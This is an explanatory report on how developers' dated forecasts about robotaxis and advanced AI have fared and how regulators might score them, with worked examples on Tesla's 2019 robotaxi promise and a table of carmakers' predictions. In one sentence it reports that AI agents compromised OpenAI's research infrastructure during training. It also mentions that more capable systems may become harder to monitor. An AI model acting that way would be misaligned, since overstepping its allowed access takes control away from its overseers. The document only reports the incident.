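# AI and self-driving car developers' capability forecasts: their track record and their use in timing regulation

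## What developers predict and why the date matters to regulators

Companies that build self-driving cars and advanced AI systems often publicly predict when their technology will be able to do a particular thing. These developer forecasts may come up on earnings calls, at product launches, in blog posts or in testimony to a legislature, and they may concern the company's own product or its whole field. The speaker usually has investors or customers in mind, but legislators and regulators hear the same dates and have to decide whether to write rules now, later or not at all.

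In April 2019 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told investors that "next year for sure" the company would have over a million robotaxis, or cars that carry passengers with no driver, on the road (quoted in Dennin, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). By December 2026 Tesla had just over 1,300, on a count cited by Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In October 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a livestream that the company could plausibly have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had the assistant on time.

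### Forecasts, targets, announcements and warnings

Musk's statement was a forecast and OpenAI's was closer to a target, though the two look alike in a headline. Musk told investors what he expected to happen and said he felt "very confident" about it. A target is a date a company works towards, which need not be the date it thinks most likely. A company may well pick a date it expects to miss, because a tight schedule keeps people working quickly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* records that Altman wrote at the time that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

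When other people repeat a developer's target, they usually turn it into a prediction. The Information called the same date, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave on the livestream, a "very specific prediction". So one date was presented as a goal, as plausible and as something OpenAI expected. A legislator who saw only the last version would have held the company to a promise that Altman had expressly declined to make. The confusion can also help the company, which can always say after a miss that the date was only a goal.

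A product announcement gives a date for something the company has already built. Tesla said in early December 2026 that its Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals, would start service in Miami on 10 December. The Cybercab already runs in Austin and Dallas, so the date depends on logistics and permission rather than new technology. Announcements should come true far more often than forecasts, so counting them as forecasts would make a company's forecasting record look better than it is.

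Warnings are harder to judge. A developer who issues one describes something that could go wrong, sometimes with a date, and hopes somebody will prevent it. In the post about its research intern, OpenAI also cautioned that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with its systems' abilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Suppose a developer warns of a 10% chance of a disaster within three years, and no disaster happens. That is weak evidence that the developer was wrong, because at 10% the likely outcome was no disaster anyway, and if governments acted on the warning, they may have prevented one.

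### Capability dates and deployment dates

A capability date is the day a system can first do a task, and a deployment date is the day it does the task for the public at a stated scale. Musk's 2019 timetable contained both. He predicted that Tesla's software would be "feature-complete" by the end of 2019, and that by the second quarter of 2020 Tesla would be satisfied that nobody in the car needed to touch the wheel or look out of the window. He expected regulators to start approving the system in at least some places by the end of 2020. He also predicted a million robotaxis, which required much more than working software because his plan relied partly on ordinary Tesla owners lending their cars to the service through an app and keeping about 70% of the fares.

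News reports differed on what Tesla predicted. CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* reported a forecast of more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event*, reported a forecast that more than a million Teslas would have the technology by the middle of 2020, ready for Tesla to switch on. The second forecast is much weaker, because Tesla could have met it by putting the right chip in a million cars, without carrying any passengers.

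The phrase "at a stated scale" matters because launches are gradual. Tesla opened its pilot in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human safety monitors. Electrek (2026) reported that by the end of March 2026 the service area had grown about twelvefold, to roughly 245 square miles, but only four to eight cars seemed to be running without a monitor on board, and Tesla supervised even those remotely. Several dates for Tesla's robotaxi deployment are therefore defensible. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. By August 2026 its cars had driven over 200 million.

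For AI in general, experts have put the two kinds of date even further apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines. Forecasts have moved much earlier since then, but the 69-year gap shows how different the answers can be to two questions that a newspaper might treat as one.

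The date a regulator needs depends on the harm it is concerned about. Robotaxis can crowd a city's streets only after companies deploy them in large numbers, but an AI system can do damage before it is deployed, inside the company training it. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A rule that applied only from public release would have taken effect too late to cover that incident.

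### Levels of driving and names for advanced AI

Self-driving forecasts have a common scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but a human must watch the road constantly and take over without notice. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to safety without human help, but it drives itself only within set limits, such as a mapped district. Level 5 has no such limits. Some suppliers advertise a "Level 2-Plus", but Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the scale, told SAE International (2021) that no such level exists.

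A forecast of "Level 4" is much easier to fulfil than it sounds, because the car only has to drive itself on a few well-mapped streets in good weather. A "Level 5" car must be able to drive itself anywhere.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases a system's level on the role its designers intend for the human, whatever the human actually does. The levels are not grades of quality, though people tend to read them that way. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. By the same logic, a company can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by leaving the driver in charge. The role of remote staff can also affect the level. In Wendling's example, a car that a distant operator steers past an obstacle with a joystick counts as Level 3, while a car that receives instructions and then steers itself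 counts as Level 4.

Advanced AI has no equivalent scale. The most common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Sarma and colleagues call "a family of related concepts". They define it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. "Superintelligence" usually means something far better than the best humans at nearly everything, and nobody has an agreed test for it. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a survey question can change the answers by ten to fifteen years.

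Altman got around this by choosing a narrower milestone. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would aim for an automated AI researcher and define what that meant, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". OpenAI defines the earlier milestone, the intern, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is much more precise than AGI, but it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need.

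### Why a regulator has to act on an expected date

Regulators have to rely on forecasts of when a technology will arrive because a rule can take years to write and bring into force. The rule lead time is the time from the decision to regulate until the rule binds anyone. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to start later.

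Suppose a rule takes three years to put in place and a developer says the technology is four years away. If the forecast is right, the regulator can wait a year before starting. If the technology arrives in two years instead, it will operate without the rule for a year even if the regulator starts today, and for two years if the regulator waits. If the technology takes eight years, a rule started today will come into force five years before there is anything to apply it to, and the regulator will have had to guess what it was regulating.

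The first risk of regulating too early is that regulators will guess wrong about what needs rules. At the same 2019 event, Musk said that within two years Tesla would "probably" stop making cars with steering wheels or pedals. A regulator who believed him might have rushed out standards for cars without these controls. In late 2026, Tesla was still only planning a version of its Model Y without them. Meanwhile, remote supervision had become a real issue, and SAE's committee settled how to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance only in its 2021 revision. An early rule can also deter useful work, for instance if compliance costs drive out a small company whose product would have been safe.

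If regulators act too late, people may get hurt in the meantime, and industry practices may become hard to change. Once thousands of cars are on the road and riders depend on them, even a sensible requirement means recalls, lawsuits and angry customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

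David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested, users have adapted and other systems have come to depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Collingridge put more weight on keeping decisions easy to reverse than on better prediction, which he did not think would solve the problem.

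A developer's forecast bears directly on the dilemma because it amounts to an estimate of how long the technology will remain easy to regulate. A regulator who believes a date that is too early is likely to make a rule prematurely, while a date that is too late encourages delay.

### Why developers gain from both early and late dates, and why outsiders listen

The person giving the estimate is often an interested party, someone who gains or loses according to whether the audience believes it. It is tempting to assume that developers always exaggerate how soon their products will arrive, and an early date can certainly help with investors. Tesla's shares ended the day of Musk's robotaxi promise down 21% for the year, and the company was two days from reporting its quarterly results. (If the aim was to lift the share price, it failed that day: the 21% includes a drop of 3.9% on the day itself.)

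Tesla had reason to give regulators a more modest forecast than it gave investors. In late 2020 it was testing a system it called Full Self-Driving with customers in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, asked what the system was. In a December letter quoted by Electrek, Tesla's lawyers replied that they did not expect "significant enhancements" to how its city-driving feature detected and responded to events. The system would remain at Level 2 even after full release, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). That put it outside the DMV's definition of autonomous, as CarBuzz reported, so it needed no autonomous-vehicle permit. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year,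 as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. The letter concerned one feature and Musk was talking about the car as a whole, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But they would have given a regulator and a shareholder very different ideas of when the car would drive itself.

Outsiders still listen to developers, with good reason. Developers see systems they have not released, know what they plan to build next and can measure things that nobody else can. In its September post, for example, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI described its measurements as preliminary, but no outsider could have compiled that figure. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid progress and conclude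 that the leading labs are best placed to track it. Outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

That advantage is strongest for systems that already exist and much weaker for problems nobody has solved yet. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

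The person who announces the date does not always know the work best. In March 2021, California DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Tesla's Autopilot software, about Elon Musk's claim that full autonomy would arrive that year. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," the head of the department's autonomous vehicles branch wrote in a memo. The legal advocacy group PlainSite published the department's records two months later, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

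## Collecting and scoring dated predictions

When a developer gives a regulator a date, the regulator can check how the developer's earlier dates turned out. The result depends heavily on who kept the record, because a critic who searches for broken promises will find plenty, while a company's press office will remember the ones it kept. The best protection is to make each choice before the outcome can influence it. The collector first decides whose statements count, records exactly what they said, writes a test for each statement and settles how to treat repeated statements, and only then looks up what happened and calculates a score.

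### Choosing the sample

The collector needs a rule that someone else could apply without knowing how any prediction turned out. One such rule would be to include every dated statement about driverless operation that chief executives of companies with California testing permits made on earnings calls between 2016 and 2022. Transcripts of these calls exist whether or not anyone found them interesting, so the sample would include dull, accurate predictions as well as conspicuous failures. Collecting "well-known predictions about self-driving cars" would over-represent failures, because predictions often become well known by failing.

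Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes only predictions that failed. It lists 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Because of how they were selected, they can't be used to calculate a hit rate, and Keenable doesn't offer one. Keenable notes that only two of the 44 were too pessimistic, but this is weak evidence that forecasters lean towards optimism, since a search for missed deadlines mostly finds people who set early ones and leaves out forecasts with no deadline, such as "not for decades".

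AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes, but it covers only "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and one had come true, a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, made three of the four forecasts that failed. Developers therefore got none of their three settled forecasts right, but three are too few to show much about their accuracy, and these were selected for being loud.

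The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, does far better on its own predictions. It publishes roughly ten a year, doesn't change their wording afterwards, and grades every one in the next edition, so embarrassing misses can't be left out. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. But the same people choose the predictions and grade them, so the report advises readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion.

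Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, keeps a record of self-driving forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) returned to a 2017 set of 20 predictions by major executives. The target dates for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none of the 18 had come true, even late. Because the set predates the outcomes, nobody can have chosen the predictions for having failed, although somebody may have chosen them for their boldness.

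| Tracker | How a prediction gets in | Number settled | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | The authors publish about ten a year and grade them all | 69 | 48%, or 57% with half credit |
| AI Forecast Ledger | It is among the "loudest" public predictions | 5 | 20% |
| Brooks | An executive made it about self-driving cars, in a set from 2017 | 18 | 0% |
| Keenable | It missed its deadline | 44 | 0%, by construction |

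Selection explains only part of the spread. The State of AI Report mostly predicts what other people will do within a year, while the executives were predicting their own industry several years out. Difficulty also matters, and the State of AI Report notes that it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Before applying any of these percentages to a developer's new forecast, a regulator should ask whether that forecast would have been included in the sample.

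### Recording what the speaker said

For each statement, the collector records the exact words, the date, the audience, and every hedge and condition. A recording or transcript is much better than a news report, because reporters at the same event can report different forecasts. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reports that Musk said at Tesla's investor day in April 2019 that over a million cars would have full self-driving "software" within a year. The live notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video Is Live* (2019) have him promising the "computer, hardware, everything". Only the first version required Tesla to solve self-driving. The event was filmed, so a collector can check what he said.

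A wrong date does even more damage. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) dates Musk's line about having over a million robotaxis "next year for sure" to January 2024. This appears to be the 2019 quotation with the wrong year. A collector who trusted the report would add a forecast that Musk may never have made, with a deadline of December 2025 instead of December 2020. By December 2026, the misdated forecast would have taken about 1.5 times as long as promised, while the real one has taken about 4.5 times as long.

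People tend to drop hedges when they repeat a quotation. Keenable acknowledges that its list of failures includes an Altman prediction containing the word "might", some of Mark Zuckerberg's stated goals, and a forecast in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of probabilities. Keenable graded Legg on the early end of his range, but a forecaster who gives something a small chance of happening by 2020 and a larger chance by 2030 has not failed if it doesn't happen by 2020.

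Conditions such as "subject to regulatory approval" need a separate scoring rule. If approval is a true condition and the regulator refuses it, the forecast is void and scorers should drop it from the sample. But a speaker may also be predicting the approval. Reisinger reported in 2019 that Tesla's robotaxis would start in 2020 "pending regulatory approval", which sounds like a condition. But Dennin quotes Musk as saying that Tesla would not have approval everywhere but would have it somewhere by the end of the following year, so a failure to get any approval by then counts against him.

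Under a workable rule, a condition of regulatory approval excuses a missed forecast only if the company had a finished system, applied for permission and was refused or kept waiting. Otherwise any developer could blame a regulator it had never approached. Bloomberg News reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) that, almost seven years after the forecast, Tesla had not applied for a California permit to test cars without safety drivers.

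### Writing the test

Resolution criteria turn a sentence from a speech into a question with a yes or no answer. Researchers who write forecasting questions for AI models have had to spell out these criteria, because a model will exploit or misread any gap in them. The instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) call for the exact conditions, date and source that will settle the question. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) distinguishes "by" a month from "in" a month. An event in March satisfies "by June" but not "in June". An executive's "next year" should usually be read as "by the end of next year".

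The test should also match the claim. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024. But Hinton's five-year deadline applied to what the software could do. Hospitals might well have kept hiring radiologists after software overtook them at reading scans, since radiologists do other work too. Two entries would be fairer, one for the capability and one for the advice about training, each with its own evidence.

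How strictly a scorer defines "driverless" can decide whether a prediction counts as correct. Brooks doesn't count a taxi as driverless if remote staff help it out of difficulties, and he says all the American robotaxi services have relied on such staff. His definition makes the executives' record look worse and improves his own. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he did not mark himself wrong because there were humans in the loop. Remote advice does not rule out Level 4 on the SAE scale, so a scorer using that scale would probably count Waymo's service as driverless and mark Brooks's prediction wrong.

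Partial credit gives scorers even more discretion. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) rated the accuracy of 81 old forecast statements on a scale. If a statement must be at least half right to pass, 66 pass (81%). If it must be more than half right, 59 pass (73%). If the technology only had to still look promising when the assessors checked, at least 72 pass (89%). All three tests are reasonable, so the scorer has to choose one before seeing which gives the highest pass rate.

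Ideally, the evidence comes from someone other than the forecaster. OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it declared its research intern on time. Even a true company figure can be too ambiguous to use. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. That announcement could not show whether a criterion of "10 million miles without a human supervisor" had been met.

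### Deciding how to count repeated claims

According to Axios' *Musk* (2025), Musk has been predicting a million robotaxis since 2019. If he repeats the prediction every year and the cars don't come, he has made many false statements. But they all depend on the same unsolved engineering problem, so they give much less information than the same number of misses on unrelated subjects.

Suppose an executive announces every January for seven years that a product is a year away, and it arrives at the end of the seventh year. If a collector counts every statement, the executive was right one time in seven. If the collector counts only one statement per claim, the executive's record is 0% when the collector keeps the first statement and 100% when the collector keeps the last. The measured delay also depends on this choice. The actual wait was seven times the predicted wait for the first statement,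 equal to it for the last, and four times as long on average across all seven.

Predictions can legitimately be counted by statement or by claim, depending on the question. Counting every statement shows how often an executive's "next year" comes true, while counting each claim once shows how good the executive is at judging technology. For timing a rule, the first public statement of each claim is usually the best choice, since that is when a regulator would have begun to prepare. Later revisions can be recorded under it.

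Keenable counts every statement separately, so Musk supplies six of its 44 entries, or about 14%. With one entry per person, he would supply one of 30, or about 3%. Different people can also repeat each other. If five carmakers all predicted 2021 because their rivals had, their misses are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones.

### Hit rate and wait multiple

The hit rate is the simplest score:

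**Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)**

A track record should include only predictions whose deadlines have passed, because a prediction can come true early but can't be counted as a miss until its deadline. Suppose three of ten five-year forecasts come true in the second year and the rest never do. A tracker that counts every settled forecast will show three hits out of three at the end of the second year, but the success rate after five years will be 30%. Scoring all the forecasts made in the same year together, once their deadlines have passed, avoids this problem.

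A hit rate also treats a day late and a decade late as the same failure. The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The authors marked it as a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A regulator who had prepared for that in 2019 would have been early, which is different from being wrong. Musk made a similar defence of himself at the 2019 event: "Sometimes I'm not on time," he said. "But I get it done." The wait multiple is a way to test that defence:

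**Wait multiple = (date of event − date of statement) ÷ (promised date − date of statement)**

A multiple of 1 means the event came on the promised date, 0.5 means it took half as long as promised, and 3 means it took three times as long. The multiple should appear alongside the delay itself, because a product promised in one month that takes three has the same multiple as one promised in ten years that takes thirty, but only the second delay would matter much to a legislature.

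A prediction that is still unmet has no final multiple yet, only a minimum. If a company promised a product in two years and six have passed, the multiple is at least 3. Leaving such cases out removes the worst forecasts and makes the company's record look better than it is. Recording the multiple as 3, as though the product had arrived today, has the same effect to a lesser degree.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, also works here. For example, three of five forecasts might have come true, at multiples of 1, 2 and 3, while the other two are unmet and have reached 1.5 and 4 so far.

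- At a multiple of 1, one of the five comes true, which leaves 80% unmet.
- The forecast that has reached only 1.5 then leaves the calculation, since nobody knows what it will do next.
- At 2, one of the remaining three comes true, so the unmet share falls by a third, to 53%.
- At 3, one of the remaining two comes true, and the unmet share halves to 27%.

The unmet share first drops below half at 3, so the median wait multiple is 3. Ignoring the two unmet forecasts would have given a median of 2. The method assumes that the unmet forecasts will behave like the others, which is doubtful if the technology has recently sped up or if some of the predictions will never come true. When most of a developer's forecasts are unmet, the method may give only a lower bound for the median.

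### Brier score and calibration table

Neither of these measures takes account of how sure the speaker was. A company that gives a date a 20% chance and misses it has done nothing wrong. The Brier score handles this by measuring the distance between each stated probability and what happened:

**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²**

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the probability the speaker gave to each one, and o is 1 if it came true and 0 if not. The symbol Σ means adding up the squared gaps for all the predictions.

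Suppose a company makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and two come true. Each correct prediction adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 6.5, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.65. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, much better than the company.

Someone who said 20% every time would have added 0.64 for each of the two predictions that came true and 0.04 for each of the eight that didn't, for a total of 1.6 and a score of 0.16. A forecaster can get this impressive-looking score without distinguishing the predictions that came true from the rest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) divides the Brier score into calibration and "resolution", which here means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen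 than to the things that don't. The person who always says 20% has perfect calibration on this set and no resolution. If a regulator had the staff to prepare for only two of the ten technologies, those forecasts wouldn't help it choose which two.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 in an AI forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, where participants gave probabilities. Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, so they allow a fair comparison only between people who answered the same ones. The small difference between 0.146 and 0.16 therefore doesn't show that the participants were only slightly better than the person who always says 20%.

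A calibration table shows where the errors lie. The scorer groups predictions by stated confidence and, for each group, compares the expected number of hits with the actual number:

**Expected hits = stated probability × number of predictions**

Suppose the company from the example had also made ten predictions at 50% and ten at 20%:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Expected hits | Actual hits |
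|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 2 |

This company's forecasts are well calibrated when it considers an outcome unlikely, but very unreliable when it is confident. A regulator could keep using its cautious forecasts and heavily discount the confident ones.

How much the table shows depends on how independent its entries are. If the ten confident predictions were unrelated and each had a 90% chance of coming true, two or fewer would come true less than once in two million tries. If they were ten versions of one claim, nearly all of them could fail together, and that would happen to a well-calibrated speaker one time in ten.

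### Turning "confident" into a number

Executives rarely give probabilities, so a scorer who wants to calculate a Brier score has to convert phrases such as "very confident" into percentages. The scorer might set "for sure" at 95%, "very confident" at 90%, "expect" at 80% and "probably" at 70%, record these values before checking any outcomes, and use them for every speaker.

The objection is that the scorer is grading a number the speaker never gave. People mean very different things by the same phrase. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on intelligence estimates, found in 1951 that colleagues who had all agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean odds from about 20% to 80%. An executive on a stage may not have any probability in mind, and may say "very confident" more as a sales pitch than as a statement of belief.

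This is a good objection to quoting a developer's Brier score to two decimal places, but it does less to weaken the broad verdict. In the example of ten predictions and two hits, reading the company's language as 70% instead of 90% improves its score from 0.65 to 0.41, which is still far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The exact numbers don't matter much if a conclusion holds for every plausible translation of the words into probabilities. Otherwise, the scorer should report that the words were too vague to grade.

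A scorer can also group statements by their wording instead of translating them into probabilities. If a chief executive has said "very confident" 15 times and been right three times, then "very confident" from that person has meant about a 20% chance of being right. This requires no guess about what the executive believed, and a regulator can use the figure to interpret the phrase the next time the executive says it.

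A date given without a probability or confidence word can't show whether the speaker was overconfident. "We'll have it in 2028" might be a date the speaker thinks almost certain, the middle of a wide range, which the speaker should expect to miss half the time, or a target with a one in five chance. A speaker who hits 20% of such dates may have privately thought 20% was about right. A long run of misses would still show that the dates come too early, and a regulator can correct for that with the wait multiple. Another problem is that few of the big forecasts about advanced AI have come due. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses.

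### Tesla's April 2019 forecast under three tests

On 22 April 2019 Musk made at least two predictions about robotaxis. He said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the following year, though not in every jurisdiction. He also said that over a million would be on the road in a year, or perhaps a year and three months, but "next year for sure".

The most lenient test of the first prediction is whether Tesla had started a paid robotaxi service. Tesla started one in Austin on 22 June 2025, when customers began paying a flat $4.20 a ride, as Condon reported. The test is lenient because a Tesla employee sat in the passenger seat and, according to CleanTechnica's notes, Musk had promised robotaxis "with no one in them".

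A stricter test is the first ride without a monitor in the car. Musk announced this on 22 January 2026, and Tesla's head of AI said that "a few" cars were running this way. Tesla has not yet reached a million robotaxis, so that prediction has no fulfilment date. In Texas, where most of its driverless service areas are, Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis registered by 4 December 2026, up from about 1,300 in early November.

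Musk's deadline is also debatable. It was 31 December 2020, about 20 months after the prediction, if he is held to "next year for sure", but July 2020 if he is held to a year and three months.

| Test | Date met | Actual wait | Wait multiple, if due by the end of 2020 | Wait multiple, if due in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paid service, with a monitor in the car | 22 June 2025 | 6 years 2 months | 3.6 | 4.9 |
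| First ride without a monitor in the car | 22 January 2026 | 6 years 9 months | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| A million robotaxis | Unmet on 5 December 2026 | Over 7 years 7 months | 4.5 so far | 6.1 so far |

All three predictions missed, so a hit rate would not distinguish between them. The wait multiples for the two Austin launches are close together because seven months is a small part of a wait of more than six years. The multiple for the million robotaxis is 4.5, only a little worse than the others, but it is a minimum and will keep rising until Tesla has a million. The cars registered in Texas are about 0.2% of that number.

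The January 2026 date is disputed. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) reported that Tesla had moved the monitors into cars that followed the robotaxis. A week after the announcement, no rider had reported an unmonitored ride, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026). David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast who travelled to Austin, took 42 rides and had a monitor on every one. Musk had set a stricter standard in 2019, when he told investors, "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." The Austin service did not meet that standard at launch because it was limited to a geofenced area.

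The argument over January barely changes the wait multiple, though. If a scorer decided that a proper unmonitored service began at the end of June 2026 instead, the multiple would rise from 4.0 to 4.2. Holding Musk to 15 months instead of the end of 2020 raises it more, to 5.4.

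## Scoring the self-driving car companies

Musk's competitors missed their dates too. Between 2012 and 2018, Google, Lyft and most of the large carmakers named a year by which they expected self-driving cars, and nearly all of those years have passed.

### Sixteen predictions from a dozen companies

Half of the predictions in the table below come from *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, a record of what 11 of the largest carmakers had predicted. The consulting firm Emerj compiled it in 2019, before most of the deadlines, so it can't have picked predictions because they failed. The quotations are more useful than Emerj's own assessments, since the firm concluded from a video that Tesla's Autopilot could manage Level 4 driving on highways.

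Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, made two of the predictions in September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars at Google. Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012) quotes him as saying that people could count on one hand the years until they could experience the technology. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported his longer forecast that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. Nissan (2013) made its promise in a press release, and Fortune (2015) reported an answer given at a press briefing by Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project. The Ford, General Motors (GM) and Waymo predictions come from company announcements. Lyft's comes from *The Third Transportation Revolution*, a 2016 essay by its co-founder John Zimmer.

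A private car counts as self-driving only at Level 3 or above, and a taxi only if nobody is on board to take over the driving. A deadline given as a year means 31 December of that year, and a statement dated only by its year is treated as made on 1 July. A repeated claim doesn't get its own row. For example, Anthony Levandowski, who managed Google's project, said Google expected to release the technology within five years, according to TechRadar's *Google wants some form of self-driving cars on roads by 2018*. His statement has no row because it repeated Brin's forecast with a later deadline.

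| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Wait multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People can experience it within "one hand" of years | September 2017 | Late: Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 | Mountain View Voice |
| Brin, same event | Commercially available within a decade | September 2022 | Met by the same service | 0.8 | MPR News |
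| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, August 2013 | "Multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020" | End of 2020 | Unmet | 1.8 so far | Nissan |
| Toyota, 2015 | Self-driving on highways in 2020 | End of 2020 | Unmet | 2.1 so far | Emerj |
| Chris Urmson, Google, October 2015 | A self-driving car on sale in about four years | October 2019 | Unmet | 2.8 so far | Fortune |
| Honda, 2016 | Self-driving on highways by 2020 | End of 2020 | Late: Level 3 car in Japan in March 2021 | 1.0 | Emerj |
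| Byungyong You, Hyundai, 2016 | "Targeting for the highway in 2020" | End of 2020 | Unmet | 2.3 so far | Emerj |
| Håkan Samuelsson, Volvo, 2016 | A car that drives "fully autonomously on the highway by 2021" | End of 2021 | Unmet | 1.9 so far | Emerj |
| BMW, 2016 | "Highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021" | End of 2021 | Late: Level 3 car in Germany in March 2024 | 1.4 | Emerj |
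| Sergio Marchionne, Fiat-Chrysler, 2016 | Self-driving cars could be on the road by 2021 | End of 2021 | Met in October 2020, in Waymo's Chrysler minivans | 0.8 | Emerj |
| Gill Pratt, Toyota, 2016 | Several companies running Level 4 cars in specific areas within a decade | Mid-2026 | Met in 2022 by Waymo, Cruise and China's Baidu | 0.6 | Emerj |
| Ford, August 2016 | A taxi with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | End of 2021 | Unmet: Ford shut down its self-driving partner in 2022 | 1.9 so far | Company announcement |
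| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | September 2021 | Unmet | 2.0 so far | Zimmer's essay |
| Daimler, 2017 | Level 4 and 5 cars in cities "by the beginning of the next decade" | End of 2022, read generously | Unmet | 1.7 so far | Emerj |
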